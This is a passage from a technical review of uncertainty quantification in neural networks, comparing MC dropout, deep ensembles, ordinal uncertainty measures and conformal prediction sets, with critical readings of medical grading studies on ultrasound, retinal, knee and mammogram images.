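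Gal and Ghahramani had anticipated this objection. In their carbon dioxide test, networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 differed early in training, but their uncertainties were almost indistinguishable by the end. In Keerthana and Hussain's experiment, the same change of rate doubled the model uncertainty. They stopped training when the held-out loss no longer improved, which may have been too early for the networks to converge in Gal and Ghahramani's sense. But stopping early is common practice, so users cannot assume that the rate will stop mattering.

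The other reply is to fit the dropout rate to the data. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the uncertainties need not converge unless training also optimizes the dropout rates. Gal and colleagues published a method for doing this in 2017. The 2022 paper adds that uncertainties from untuned rates may be good enough for ranking inputs, even if their absolute size is wrong. Ranking is enough for choosing which recordings to send to a cardiologist, but adding model variance to data variance requires both to be the right size.

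Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) used three automatic search methods to choose the dropout rate and other settings in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*. On an artificial problem with two rings of points, the ECE fell from 7.2% to between 3.4% and 3.7%, while accuracy stayed within half a percentage point. With more noise, the best method reduced the ECE from 9.5% to 4.5%, but another reduced it only to 8.2%.

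Their loss adds the entropy of every pass to the cross-entropy, whether the prediction is right or wrong, so it rewards false certainty about recordings on which graders differ. For an input whose labels split evenly between two classes, and with two passes that agree, the expected loss is 2.08 for a prediction of 50% and 1.85 for a prediction of 90%. Choosing the dropout rate by a proper scoring rule on held-out grades would avoid rewarding this overconfidence.

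### Variation that need not shrink with more data

Model uncertainty should fall as relevant data accumulate. Osband argued in 2016 that dropout does not guarantee this, and *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) corrects and extends his analysis with a very simple network. Suppose K units each stay on with probability p, all have the same weight, and their sum predicts a single number. If the training labels have mean m, the weight that minimizes the squared error gives a variance between passes of

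variance = m² × K p (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + K p)²

Under this formula, the standard deviation between passes does not depend on the number of labels or their scatter. With 100 units, a dropout rate of 0.5 and a mean label of 0.6, it is 0.06. Lowering the dropout rate to 0.1 reduces it to 0.02. Halving the mean label also halves the standard deviation, although a lower grade is no easier to estimate.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a more general argument. Duplicating every training example does not change the best weights under dropout or the variation between passes, whereas a true posterior would become narrower if the copies were new observations. The proof assumes that the weight penalty stays fixed relative to the average loss. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty shrinks as the dataset grows, so the weights could change somewhat, but a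 fixed dropout rate still does not depend on the number of examples.

These arguments show that the variation need not shrink with more data, but it can. In a large network, more data can change the weights so that the thinned networks agree more closely on familiar inputs. The model variance fell in Kendall and Gal's depth test, and the average uncertainty on familiar points fell or stayed about the same in Grefsrud and colleagues' experiment.

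Keerthana and Hussain reported that average total entropy rose from 0.519 with 174 training records to 0.613 with all 699, an apparent reversal of the expected fall in uncertainty. But their main experiment used the same full training set and network design and gave 0.526, so retraining alone changed the result by almost as much as adding data appeared to. Total entropy also includes noise in the data, which more training records would not be expected to reduce.

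### Sampling around one solution

All the masks act on the same trained weights. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* argues that MC dropout therefore describes the weights near one good solution and can miss large regions of other plausible weights. The masks produce many separate sets of weights even when the true posterior has a single peak, so this variety comes from the method rather than the data and is not evidence of a broad search.

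A deep ensemble replaces the masks with several networks trained separately, starting from different random weights. The formulas for variance and entropy then apply to the networks' outputs instead of to dropout passes. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) points out that these networks settle in different local optima, whereas dropout passes share their weights. According to *Bayesian deep learning of affordances from RGB images* (2021), ensembles also have an advantage when the number of samples is small, because training has optimized every member. A few random masks might all produce thinned networks that fit the data poorly.

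*Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) compared Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles on filling in depth measurements and labelling street scenes. Every network also predicted a distribution for the data noise, so the comparison was about how each method estimates model uncertainty. Ensembles were consistently better, but they are still an approximation, because training isn't guaranteed to reach different solutions in proportion to their posterior probability.

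### The number of passes and their cost

Predicting a spread adds almost no computation to a forward pass. Kendall and Gal's network processed an image in 150 milliseconds, and 50 dropout passes often took 50 times as long, which would be 7.5 seconds. If only the last few layers use dropout, the earlier layers need to run just once and the passes add much less time, but then the masks leave most of the weights unchanged. Gal and Ghahramani pointed out that the passes can run at the same time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that limited hardware may not allow this, and Kendall and Gal did run short of GPU memory.

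Gal and Ghahramani considered ten passes enough for a reasonable estimate. Keerthana and Hussain checked how the average entropy over their 150 test records stabilized as they added passes.

| Passes | Accuracy | Average entropy | Standard deviation of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.7% | 0.507 | 0.0123 |
| 25 | 92.7% | 0.520 | 0.0111 |
| 50 | 93.3% | 0.522 | 0.0071 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.526 | 0.0052 |
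| 200 | 92.7% | 0.525 | 0.0022 |

The differences in accuracy come from a single record. The entropy was within 4% of its final value after ten passes, but this is an average over all records, and the estimate for one patient is less stable. If the outputs of T passes follow a Gaussian, the typical relative error of their estimated variance is √(2 ÷ (T − 1)). This is 47% for 10 passes, 20% for 50 and 10% for 200. Ten passes may therefore give a good average prediction but only a rough model variance for an individual record.

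A hundred passes over all 150 records took 47.9 milliseconds, about 120 times as long as the 0.40 milliseconds for one pass. Averaging the passes did not change any predicted class. It reduced the negative log-likelihood from 0.445 to 0.370, because fewer of the network's mistakes were confident, but raised the ECE from 0.050 to 0.076.

An ensemble of five needs five training runs and five stored networks, but only five passes per input. MC dropout needs one training run, but perhaps 50 passes per input. Keerthana and Hussain describe MC dropout as needing orders of magnitude less computation than an ensemble, yet their network trained in 0.51 seconds. Five such networks would train in about 2.6 seconds and classify the test records in about 2 milliseconds. An ensemble is less practical when a network takes days to train, or when a hospital has already bought a network and cannot retrain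 it. With both methods, the computation per prediction grows with the number of passes, which has led researchers to look for one-pass substitutes.

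## Measuring spread on an ordered scale

A hospital that wants a cardiologist to recheck its most doubtful recordings has to rank them, so it must reduce each predicted label distribution to one number. The choice of measure can change which recordings come first, whether the distribution comes from one forward pass or from the average of a hundred dropout passes.

### Entropy, variance and yes-or-no questions

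For a distribution over K classes,

entropy = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit (0.69 with natural logarithms). The formula does not use the positions of the classes, so swapping the probabilities of any two classes does not change the entropy.

Variance uses positions, but needs numbers for them. If the classes count as 1 to K and μ is the average grade,

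variance = Σ p(k) × (k − μ)²

Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification in ordinal classification*, propose a measure that uses the order without an average grade. It cuts the scale at each boundary and asks a yes-or-no question there. For the ultrasound grades, the questions are whether the grade is above Poor, above Fair and above Good. If F(k) is the probability of class k or lower, the answer at that boundary has a variance of F(k) × [1 − F(k)]. This is zero when the answer is certain and 0.25 when both answers are equally likely. The measure adds the variances:

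summed binary variance = Σ F(k) × [1 − F(k)], for k from 1 to K − 1

The entropy of each answer can replace its variance in the sum.

| Probability of Poor, Fair, Good, Excellent | Entropy | Variance | Summed binary variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1 bit | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 bits | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Spread can be measured by asking whether the label is above Poor, above Fair and above Good, then summing p(1 − p) over the three questions, where p is the probability of a yes. If the probability is split evenly between Poor and Excellent, p is 0.5 for all three questions and the spread is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it is split evenly between Fair and Good, only the middle question is uncertain and the spread is 0.25. The uniform distribution has a spread of 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.625.

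Entropy is the same for the two even splits and highest for the uniform distribution. The other two measures are highest for the split between Poor and Excellent. They can be read as the disagreement between two independent gradings of the same recording. The summed binary variance is half the average number of steps between the grades, and the variance is half the average squared number of steps. Because of the squaring, the variance is 1.8 times as high for the extreme split as for the uniform distribution, compared with 1.2 times for the summed binary variance.

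Haas and Hüllermeier argue that uncertainty on an ordered scale should be greatest when half the probability lies at each end. They took this requirement from social scientists' measures of agreement in surveys, and the summed binary variance is a rescaled version of one such measure, by Blair and Lacy. But whether the requirement is appropriate depends on how harmful each mistake is. With the uniform distribution over four grades, any guess is wrong 75% of the time, but a middle grade is off by only one step on average. With the extreme split, the best guess is wrong half the time, and any guess is off by 1.5 steps on average. The uniform case is therefore worse if all wrong grades are equally harmful.

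Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that no single uncertainty measure is best and that the choice should fit the application. They build their measures from loss functions. Each measure above also equals the average of a loss when the predicted distribution is exactly right. The loss is cross-entropy for entropy, the squared error of the mean for variance, and the ranked probability score for the summed binary variance.

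CDF-Prob already calculates F at the class boundaries, so the summed binary variance takes almost no extra computation. It also avoids the weakness of g, which can be larger for a recording that nearly everyone would grade Good than for one that divides the graders between Fair and Good. In the earlier examples, the summed binary variance is 0.01 for the first kind of recording and 0.25 for the second.

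With several passes, the measure splits into a data part and a model part, as variance and entropy do. Unlike mutual information, the model part depends on how far apart the predicted classes are. It is 0.25 if one pass gives Fair a probability of 1 and another gives Good a probability of 1, and 0.75 if the two classes are Poor and Excellent. It is also above zero when the passes have the same mean but different spreads, in which case the variance of the predicted means is zero.

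### The equal-spacing assumption

Numbering the classes from 1 to K spaces neighbouring grades equally. If the true spacing is unequal, variance can rank recordings in the wrong order. With grades numbered 1 to 4, an even split between Poor and Good has a variance of 1, and an even split between Good and Excellent has a variance of 0.25. If Excellent counts as 10 instead of 4, the first variance is still 1 but the second rises to 12.25. The summed binary variance is 0.5 for the first split and 0.25 for the second under any numbering that keeps the order.

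The measure still involves a choice about the scale, because it gives every boundary the same weight. Doubt between Poor and Fair counts as much as doubt between Good and Excellent. Haas and Hüllermeier suggest a weighted sum for cases where some boundaries matter more, such as those next to the extreme classes. A hospital that repeats only the scans graded Poor could put most of the weight on the boundary between Poor and Fair.

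### Finding errors on 23 datasets

Haas and Hüllermeier compared the measures on real predictions for 23 tabular datasets with 74 to 4,898 examples and three to ten classes. For each dataset they trained an ensemble of ten boosted-tree models, each of which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Every tree used a random half of the training data, so the models differed. They used 10-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.

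Haas and Hüllermeier then simulated handing the most uncertain cases to an expert who always answers correctly. With a good uncertainty measure, the expert corrects most of the model's errors early. They scored each measure by comparing its improvement over random selection with that of a perfect ranking, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. For example, if a model makes two mistakes in ten cases and a measure ranks them first and fourth for review, the measure's score is 0.75. They calculated one score that counts all mistakes equally (misclassification) and another that weights each mistake by the number of steps between the predicted and correct classes (absolute error).

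One dataset, CMC, has 1,473 examples in three classes and shows how the two scores can favour different measures. These are the results for total uncertainty:

| Measure | Misclassification score | Absolute error score |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.359 | 0.217 |
| Summed binary variance | 0.303 | 0.289 |
| Variance | 0.253 | 0.295 |

Entropy was best for detecting wrong predictions of any kind, but variance was best for detecting those that were far off. The summed binary variance was close to variance on absolute error and not as far below entropy on misclassification.

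The same compromise made it the best measure overall. When Haas and Hüllermeier combined the results for data, model and total uncertainty and both types of error, it was significantly better than all five alternatives. It also ranked first with two other boosted-tree libraries, and ensembles of small neural networks gave similar rankings. The advantage came from absolute error, since the measures did not differ significantly on misclassification. For total uncertainty alone, they did not differ significantly on either type of error. This experiment therefore gives a hospital that uses only total uncertainty little reason to replace entropy.

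The evidence from single models is stronger. In their other study, Haas and Hüllermeier compared 14 measures on the same 23 datasets. They applied each measure to one model's predicted distribution for each case, as a user of a one-pass network would. They also added a third score, squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight. Across the three scores taken together, measures that account for distance were significantly better than entropy and two other measures that ignore it. On misclassification alone, the measures again did not differ significantly, except for one that did worse than the rest.

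That measure is zero for every distribution with a single peak, however wide. Its scores were often close to chance, which suggests that most of the predicted distributions had one peak. Measures that account for distance still helped, so their advantage does not depend on graders splitting between the extremes.

Variance performed well enough that Haas and Hüllermeier think assuming equal spacing may not be a serious limitation in practice. But their absolute and squared errors use the same numbering from 1 to K. If the real steps were unequal, the scores would contain the same mistake as the variance, so the experiments could not reveal it. Results on the smallest datasets are also very unstable. On the one with 74 examples, the standard deviation of the scores across the ten test parts was 0.3 or more for most measures.

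Haas and Hüllermeier also tested single models on a car manufacturer's decisions about goodwill claims, in which it may contribute to a repair bill. Human assessors choose a contribution from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and in most of the seven national markets they usually choose 0% or 100%. In a thesis on such ratings, Haas notes that human rating data often don't have the single peak that is expected. A measure that ignores distance would treat doubt between 0% and 100% like doubt between 0% and 10%. The measures that account for distance again outperformed the conventional ones.

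### Detecting unfamiliar data

The ranking changed when the task was to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Haas and Hüllermeier mixed each test set with an equal number of rows from a song dataset and checked whether the ensemble's model uncertainty was higher for the songs. They measured this with the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen song gets a higher model uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

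Entropy-based measures clearly outperformed variance-based ones. For the boosted trees, the sum of the entropies of the yes-or-no questions worked best. Haas and Hüllermeier point out that this task mainly concerns the inputs, so it does not differ much between ordered and unordered classes. A hospital could use the summed binary variance to find badly wrong grades and an entropy measure to find recordings from an unfamiliar machine.

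Which part of the uncertainty is measured can matter more than which formula measures it. When neural networks trained on red wine data were tested on songs, the AUC for telling the songs from the wines was 0.995 with the model part of the entropy, 0.751 with the total and almost zero with the data part. The networks predicted less noise for almost every song than for the wines because they extrapolated to confident predictions, as in Grefsrud and colleagues' experiment. The spread from a single neural network may therefore be lowest for unfamiliar inputs, where the user most needs a warning, whichever measure summarizes it. Haas and Hüllermeier explain that a boosted tree instead assigns an unfamiliar input to the nearest group of training examples, which may contain mixed labels and so give a high estimate of data noise.

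Ensemble disagreement was not always a better signal. On a dataset about computer processors, the AUC for the model part of the entropy was 0.23, so disagreement was usually lower for the songs than for the processors.

### From a distribution to a set of grades

Instead of a number, a hospital might want a set of plausible grades, such as "Fair or Good", that includes the cardiologist's grade 90% of the time. Conformal prediction produces such sets from the output of any trained model. Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, adapt it to ordered classes:

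1. Set aside some labelled recordings that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, calculate the ranked probability score of the predicted distribution against the actual grade.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new recording, calculate the score for every possible grade and keep the grades whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The ranked probability score is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed cumulative probabilities. Haas and colleagues divide it by K − 1, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Step 4 treats each candidate grade as the observed one.

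If a network predicts probabilities of 0.05 for Poor, 0.45 for Fair, 0.40 for Good and 0.10 for Excellent, the grades' scores are 0.39, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.35, respectively. With a threshold of 0.20, the set contains Fair and Good. If the network instead predicts 0.97 for Fair and 0.01 for each other grade, the set contains only Fair.

The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If the new recording comes from the same population as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is 90%, or slightly more if there are ties. The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor network usually needs larger sets to reach the stated coverage.

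The resulting set never skips a grade. Moving the candidate from grade k to k + 1 changes the score by [2F(k) − 1] ÷ (K − 1). This change is negative while F(k) is below one half and positive once it is above, so the score falls towards the median grade and then rises. Haas and colleagues argue that a set should include the middle grades even when experts split between the extremes, because leaving them out would understate the uncertainty. However, the user can't see the split, because a set of all four grades looks the same whether graders are divided between Poor and Excellent or spread evenly over the scale. *Distribution-free Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification* (Chakraborty, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) offers methods for sets with and without gaps.

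Other methods aim for the smallest set. *Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification* (2025) describes one that reduced the average set length by 14% relative to existing methods. Haas and colleagues compared this method with their own on images of breast tissue (four classes), retinas (five classes) and faces (six age groups), with a target coverage of 90%. They averaged the results over 50 random splits of the held-out images into calibration and test sets.

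| Images | Method | Coverage | Average set size | Average distance of a missed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | Ranked probability score | 91.7% | 1.79 | 1.47 |
| Breast tissue | Minimum length | 91.7% | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| Retinas | Ranked probability score | 89.8% | 3.13 | 1.15 |
| Retinas | Minimum length | 90.0% | 2.85 | 1.36 |
| Faces | Ranked probability score | 89.7% | 2.18 | 1.00 |
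| Faces | Minimum length | 90.2% | 2.30 | 1.01 |

Both methods came close to the target coverage. On the medical images, the ranked probability score gave larger sets, but when those sets missed the true class, they missed it by less. The retina network was right only 52% of the time, and its sets had to include about three of the five grades to reach 90% coverage, so the guarantee was of limited practical use there.

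### Average coverage and individual recordings

The 90% coverage is an average over recordings. Haas and colleagues note that, without assumptions about the data, conformal methods generally cannot guarantee the same coverage for each input. Coverage can be very uneven across recordings even if the network predicts every label distribution exactly.

If that is the case for a large collection with three kinds of recording, the ranked probability score gives a threshold of 0.125 for a target of 90%.

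| Share of recordings | Label distribution | Grades in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Half Fair, half Good | Fair, Good | 100% |
| 6% | All four equally likely | Fair, Good | 50% |
| 6% | Half Poor, half Excellent | None | 0% |

Average coverage is 91%, so the guarantee holds. But two kinds of recording get the same set despite very different spreads, and the most polarized recordings get an empty set because every grade has a score of 0.25. A user might mistake an empty set for certainty unless the software replaces or flags it.

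Like calibration, coverage cannot show whether a network has learned which recordings the graders disagree on. A network that always predicted the overall grade frequencies would return Fair and Good for every recording and also reach 91% coverage.

Chakraborty and colleagues also provide a stricter guarantee that holds separately for each true class. In the example, the sets never include Poor or Excellent, so coverage for those two grades is zero. A guarantee for each class would rule this out, but it would still average over clear and contested recordings with the same grade. Neither guarantee extends to a new type of ultrasound machine if the calibration recordings all came from the old ones, because the new recordings would come from a different population.

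## Side-by-side results on ordered labels

Liao and colleagues trained networks with and without a predicted distribution on the same ultrasound grades and included MC dropout among the baselines. They released the results as a preprint in 2019 and published them in *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* in 2020. The networks that predicted a distribution graded new recordings more accurately than the one with MC dropout. However, the experiment provides little evidence about which method estimates uncertainty better.

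### Five networks on the ultrasound grades

The dataset contains 14,443 recordings. The cardiologist regraded 5,151 of them and changed 47.4% of those grades. Liao and colleagues tested the networks on 971 recordings.

They trained under several label scenarios. The table gives the accuracy in the large single-label scenario, where each training recording had one grade. Other scenarios used both gradings, either averaging them or drawing one at random at each training step.

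| Method | Output | Accuracy | Gain over plain regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | Quality score | 77.1% | – |
| MC dropout | Quality score, averaged over passes | 78.1% | 1.0 points |
| PDF-Prob | Mean and spread, trained on the density | 80.3% | 3.2 points |
| CDF-Prob | Mean and spread, trained on the area over the grade's band | 81.1% | 4.0 points |
| CDF-Prob with Laplace curves | Same | 82.8% | 5.7 points |

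These accuracies follow a lenient rule, so they can be higher than the share of recordings for which a network reproduced one particular grade. The cardiologist's inconsistency limits that share. If p(k) is the probability that the cardiologist gives a recording grade k, two independent gradings agree with probability Σ p(k)². A network that always picks the most likely grade matches a single grading with probability max p(k), which can't exceed the square root of that sum. The cardiologist's gradings agreed 52.6% of the time, and the square root of 0.526 is about 0.725, so on recordings like the regraded ones, even a perfect network could match a single grade at most about 73% of the time.

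The average absolute error, on the scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 for plain regression and 0.09 for the best version of CDF-Prob. This improvement, which Liao and colleagues found statistically significant, is 8% of the width of one grade's band. The cardiologist's two gradings of the same recording differ by about 0.12 on average if we replace each grade with the midpoint of its band. Both networks' errors are therefore about as small as the cardiologist's inconsistency, so there was little room for a larger improvement.

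With 971 test recordings, one percentage point is about ten recordings. Suppose exactly one of two networks is right on each of 150 recordings. If the networks are equally good, their totals of correct predictions will typically differ by about √150, or 12, and seldom by more than 24. By this standard, MC dropout's lead over plain regression (10 recordings) could easily be chance, and so could CDF-Prob's lead over PDF-Prob (8). CDF-Prob's lead over MC dropout is 29 recordings with Gaussian curves and 46 with Laplace curves, which would be harder to attribute to chance. Changing from Gaussian to Laplace curves added 17 correct predictions, about twice as many as changing from density to area, but neither gain is large enough to be convincing alone.

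PDF-Prob leads plain regression by 31 recordings, but the paper's results section and conclusion contradict each other on whether the improvement was significant. The evidence that predicting a distribution helps is therefore stronger for CDF-Prob than for PDF-Prob, which uses the older density loss.

CDF-Prob's advantage over MC dropout was smaller when the networks trained on averaged grades. MC dropout reached 81.3% and CDF-Prob 82.9%, a gap of about 16 recordings, and their absolute errors did not differ significantly. Averaging two independent grades halves the variance of the label noise, which helps any network that predicts a mean. Part of CDF-Prob's advantage with single grades may therefore come from being less affected by noisy labels. A hospital that can afford to have its training recordings graded twice would have less reason to choose between the two methods on accuracy.

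Liao and colleagues put the extra training time for their method at 33%, so a 12-hour run would take about 16 hours. A hospital spends this extra time only once, whereas MC dropout's repeated passes add computing time for every recording the hospital grades.

### Confidence without the variation between passes

To calculate the ECE, Liao and colleagues needed a confidence for every prediction. Plain regression and MC dropout output a score, not class probabilities, so the researchers derived the confidence from the score's distance to the midpoints of the classes. For example, the confidence is high for a score of 0.625, the midpoint of Good, and low for a score of 0.5, the boundary between Fair and Good.

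This rule leaves out the variation between passes, which MC dropout is meant to provide. If the passes for one recording range from 0.61 to 0.64 and those for another range from 0.40 to 0.85, but both average 0.625, the two recordings get the same confidence. A user who judged uncertainty by the variation would trust the second prediction much less. The experiment never compared that variation with the spread from CDF-Prob.

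In the large single-label scenario, MC dropout had a lower ECE than CDF-Prob. This counts against saying that CDF-Prob was better in every respect, but it isn't evidence that the variation between passes is useful, because the confidence did not use that variation. The ECE is also hard to interpret alongside a lenient accuracy rule. If a recording is equally likely to be graded Fair or Good, a network should give each grade a probability of 50%. If the rule accepts either grade, the prediction always counts as correct, and an ECE based on that rule would treat the 50% confidence as a large error.

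The paper's subtitle is "Automatic Estimation of Intra-observer Variability in 2D Echocardiography Quality Assessment", and the 5,151 pairs of gradings recorded that variability directly. But Liao and colleagues did not check the predicted spread against them. They could have sorted the recordings by predicted spread and counted how often the cardiologist changed the grade in each group. The higher accuracy shows that learning a spread helped the network place the mean, but without such a check, the values of g could still be too large, too small or in the wrong order.

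The baseline regression network was trained with dropout, so its 77.1% accuracy already includes any benefit dropout has in reducing overfitting. The one-point gain from MC dropout therefore measures only the effect of leaving dropout on during testing.

The scores also come from ensembles of five networks. Averaging five networks removes some of the random variation between training runs, which leaves less for dropout passes to average out. The one-pass methods therefore used five passes, one through each network, to get their listed accuracies. A hospital that installs a single CDF-Prob network would probably get somewhat lower accuracy. Disagreement among the five networks could have served as a third estimate of uncertainty, alongside g and the variation between passes.

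The ultrasound comparison also changes both the number of passes and the type of output. *PULSE* (2026), which describes a one-pass method for medical images, makes its comparison fairer by giving the multi-pass baselines a Gaussian likelihood output, so that their total variance includes data noise. The MC dropout baseline for the ultrasound grades had no such output, although Kendall and Gal had used this design in 2017, two years before the ultrasound preprint.

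A test of the uncertainty estimates would at least have to use the variation between passes. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) does this for networks that estimate depth from photographs, comparing the variance predicted by the Gaussian version with the variance across the dropout version's passes. Even then, a difference between the two variances would not by itself show that either is wrong.

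### Fifty passes for a score between the grades

Repeated passes can improve the prediction itself, even if nobody uses the variation between them. In *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network trained on a few coarse grades can place images on a finer scale. The 2023 preprint, *A generalized framework to predict continuous scores from medical ordinal labels*, has the same design and main results.

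The study used three sets of images:

- 5,611 photographs of the retinas of premature babies, with three grades for abnormal blood vessels (normal, pre-plus and plus). Five experts ranked 100 further photographs by severity.
- 14,273 knee X-rays, with five grades of osteoarthritis. Three experts ranked 100 of the test images.
- 83,034 mammograms, with four grades of breast density. For 1,892 of the test images, commercial software supplied a continuous measurement.

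Hoebel and colleagues trained four types of network. The first was an ordinary classifier, whose continuous score is the average grade weighted by the predicted probabilities, with the grades numbered from 0. The second was an ordinal classifier, which predicts the probability that the grade is above each boundary and adds up these probabilities. For three grades with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the first score is 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2. The second score is also 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, the sum of the probabilities of being above the first and second grades. The third type was plain regression on the grade numbers, and the fourth was a twin network, which measures how different an image is from ten reference images of the lowest grade.

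They trained each type without dropout and then with it, using 50 passes per test image for the dropout versions. The dropout rate was 0.2 for the retina and knee images and 0.1 for the mammograms. The table shows the mean squared error between the predicted and reference ranks, after dividing both by the highest rank. Each cell gives the error without dropout, then with it.

| Network | Retinas | Knees | Mammograms |
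|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.027 → 0.010 | 0.023 → 0.019 | 0.018 → 0.016 |
| Ordinal classifier | 0.015 → 0.009 | 0.024 → 0.022 | 0.016 → 0.015 |
| Regression | 0.026 → 0.017 | 0.023 → 0.019 | 0.015 → 0.011 |
| Twin network | 0.020 → 0.013 | 0.022 → 0.020 | 0.013 → 0.012 |

A squared error of 0.027 means that a typical image is about 16 places off in a ranking of 100, and 0.010 means about 10 places. Random ranks would give 0.167. The study also reports that Spearman's rank correlation rose in all twelve comparisons, but this is not separate evidence because, without ties, the correlation is approximately 1 minus 6 times the squared error. Errors of 0.027 and 0.010 therefore correspond to the reported correlations of 0.84 and 0.94.

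Hoebel and colleagues report that all twelve improvements were statistically significant, but their test overstates the certainty. They resampled the test images 500 times, calculated the error each time and applied a t-test to the results. A t-test treats the 500 values as independent observations, so running more resamples makes any difference look more significant, even though it adds no new images. For the ordinary classifier on knees, the errors with their 95% margins are 0.023 ± 0.008 and 0.019 ± 0.006. The difference is about 0.8 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, but the t-test would put it at about 17. A paired comparison on the same images could be more sensitive than the 0.8 figure suggests. The improvements for the ordinary classifier on retinas and for regression on mammograms, at 3.5 and 5.5 standard errors, are large enough that they don't depend on the t-test.

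Averaging helps an ordinary classifier because it can turn disagreement between dropout passes into intermediate scores. A classifier trained on single grades is often overconfident, so its scores cluster near whole numbers, and images of different severity get nearly the same score. Hoebel and colleagues saw this pattern on all three datasets. Near a boundary, however, different dropout masks may put the same image on different sides. If 30 of the 50 passes return about 0 and 20 return about 1, the average is about 0.4, which places the image between the two grades.

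An output suited to ordered labels can provide much of dropout's benefit in one pass. On the retinas, replacing the ordinary classifier with an ordinal one reduced the error from 0.027 to 0.015 without dropout, about 70% of the improvement that 50 passes gave the ordinary classifier. On the mammograms, a single pass through the regression or twin network had a lower error than 50 passes through the ordinary classifier. On the knees, however, the ordinal classifier did slightly worse than the ordinary one (0.024 against 0.023), and the regression and twin networks did about as well as the ordinary one. This contradicts the abstract's claim that models using the order of the grades outperformed the ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier with dropout also tied for sixth place out of eight on the mammograms, despite the claim in the discussion that it was always among the best.

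A second test on the retinal photographs used 467 images that five experts had rated from 1 to 9. Without dropout, the ordinary classifier gave most images rated 1 to 3 a score near zero, and its scores for images rated 4 ranged over the entire scale. With dropout, the scores from every type of network came closer to the experts' median rating. Dropout also improved the match with changes in a baby's rating between visits for three of the four types, all except regression.

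On the mammograms, the radiologists' four grades, which were used as training labels, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the software's measurement, compared with 0.80 for the grades predicted by the classifier with dropout. A classifier can follow the measurement more closely than its training labels do when errors in individual labels average out, here over 70,293 training images.

All these tests concern where a prediction falls on the scale. Hoebel and colleagues describe the variance across passes as a measure of model uncertainty, but they evaluated only the average. Their results therefore support using repeated passes to get a finer score, but leave the uncertainty measure untested. They also treated the training grades as correct, although they note that graders often disagree near the boundaries, and left the effect of noisy grades to future work. They did not compare the method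 with a deep ensemble.

### Training with dropout and testing with it

The networks without dropout in that study differed from the others in both training and testing, so the gain may not come from the 50 passes alone. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, separates the two effects. They measured how consistently a network grades two images of the same patient from the same visit, using the same three conditions plus photographs for cervical cancer screening. The knee dataset had only one image per visit, so they flipped each image horizontally to make the second.

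In an example of the problem the study aimed to solve, a network without dropout gave one photograph of a precancerous cervix a score of 0.01, meaning normal, and another photograph from the same visit a score of 0.98, meaning precancer. Neither score indicated any uncertainty.

For the classifiers, the share of patients whose two images received different grades fell by an average of 7 percentage points with dropout. Dropout also narrowed the 95% limits of agreement, the range that contains most differences between the two scores, by 16 points. For the ordinal classifier on cervical images, disagreement fell from 37% to 28%. The probabilities also became more accurate, as the Brier score (the mean squared error of predicted probabilities) fell by an average of 0.031.

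Part of this improvement did not depend on repeated passes, since ordinary classifiers trained with dropout were already more consistent than those trained without it, even with dropout off during testing. More passes improved consistency further, with little or no gain after about 20. The later study's 50 passes were therefore probably more than necessary for its average scores.

Regression networks did not benefit consistently from dropout. Disagreement fell from 31% to 19% on the cervical images but rose from 16% to 47% on the retinal images. Accuracy fell from 86% to 79% on the retinal images and from 70% to 61% on the knee images. In the later study, however, dropout improved a regression network's ranking of retinal images. Both results can be true, because shifting all scores equally leaves the ranking unchanged but can move many images across a class boundary. The studies also used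 different retinal test images, and those in the earlier study showed views of the eye that were absent from training.

MC dropout's small gain on the ultrasound grades looks less surprising given that its baseline was a regression network, the type that benefited least, and had already been trained with dropout. The 78.1% accuracy is a fair result for that design, but a classifier with repeated dropout passes might have come closer to CDF-Prob's accuracy.

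### A predicted distribution combined with resampling

A third experiment added repeated predictions to a network that already predicted a full distribution. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Depth Estimation via Constrained Ordinal Regression*, estimated the distance to each point in a photograph. They divided the range of distances into ordered bins that widen with distance. With 80 bins between 1 and 80 metres, for example, each boundary is 5.6% farther away than the last, so the nearest bin is about 6 centimetres wide and the farthest about 4 metres.

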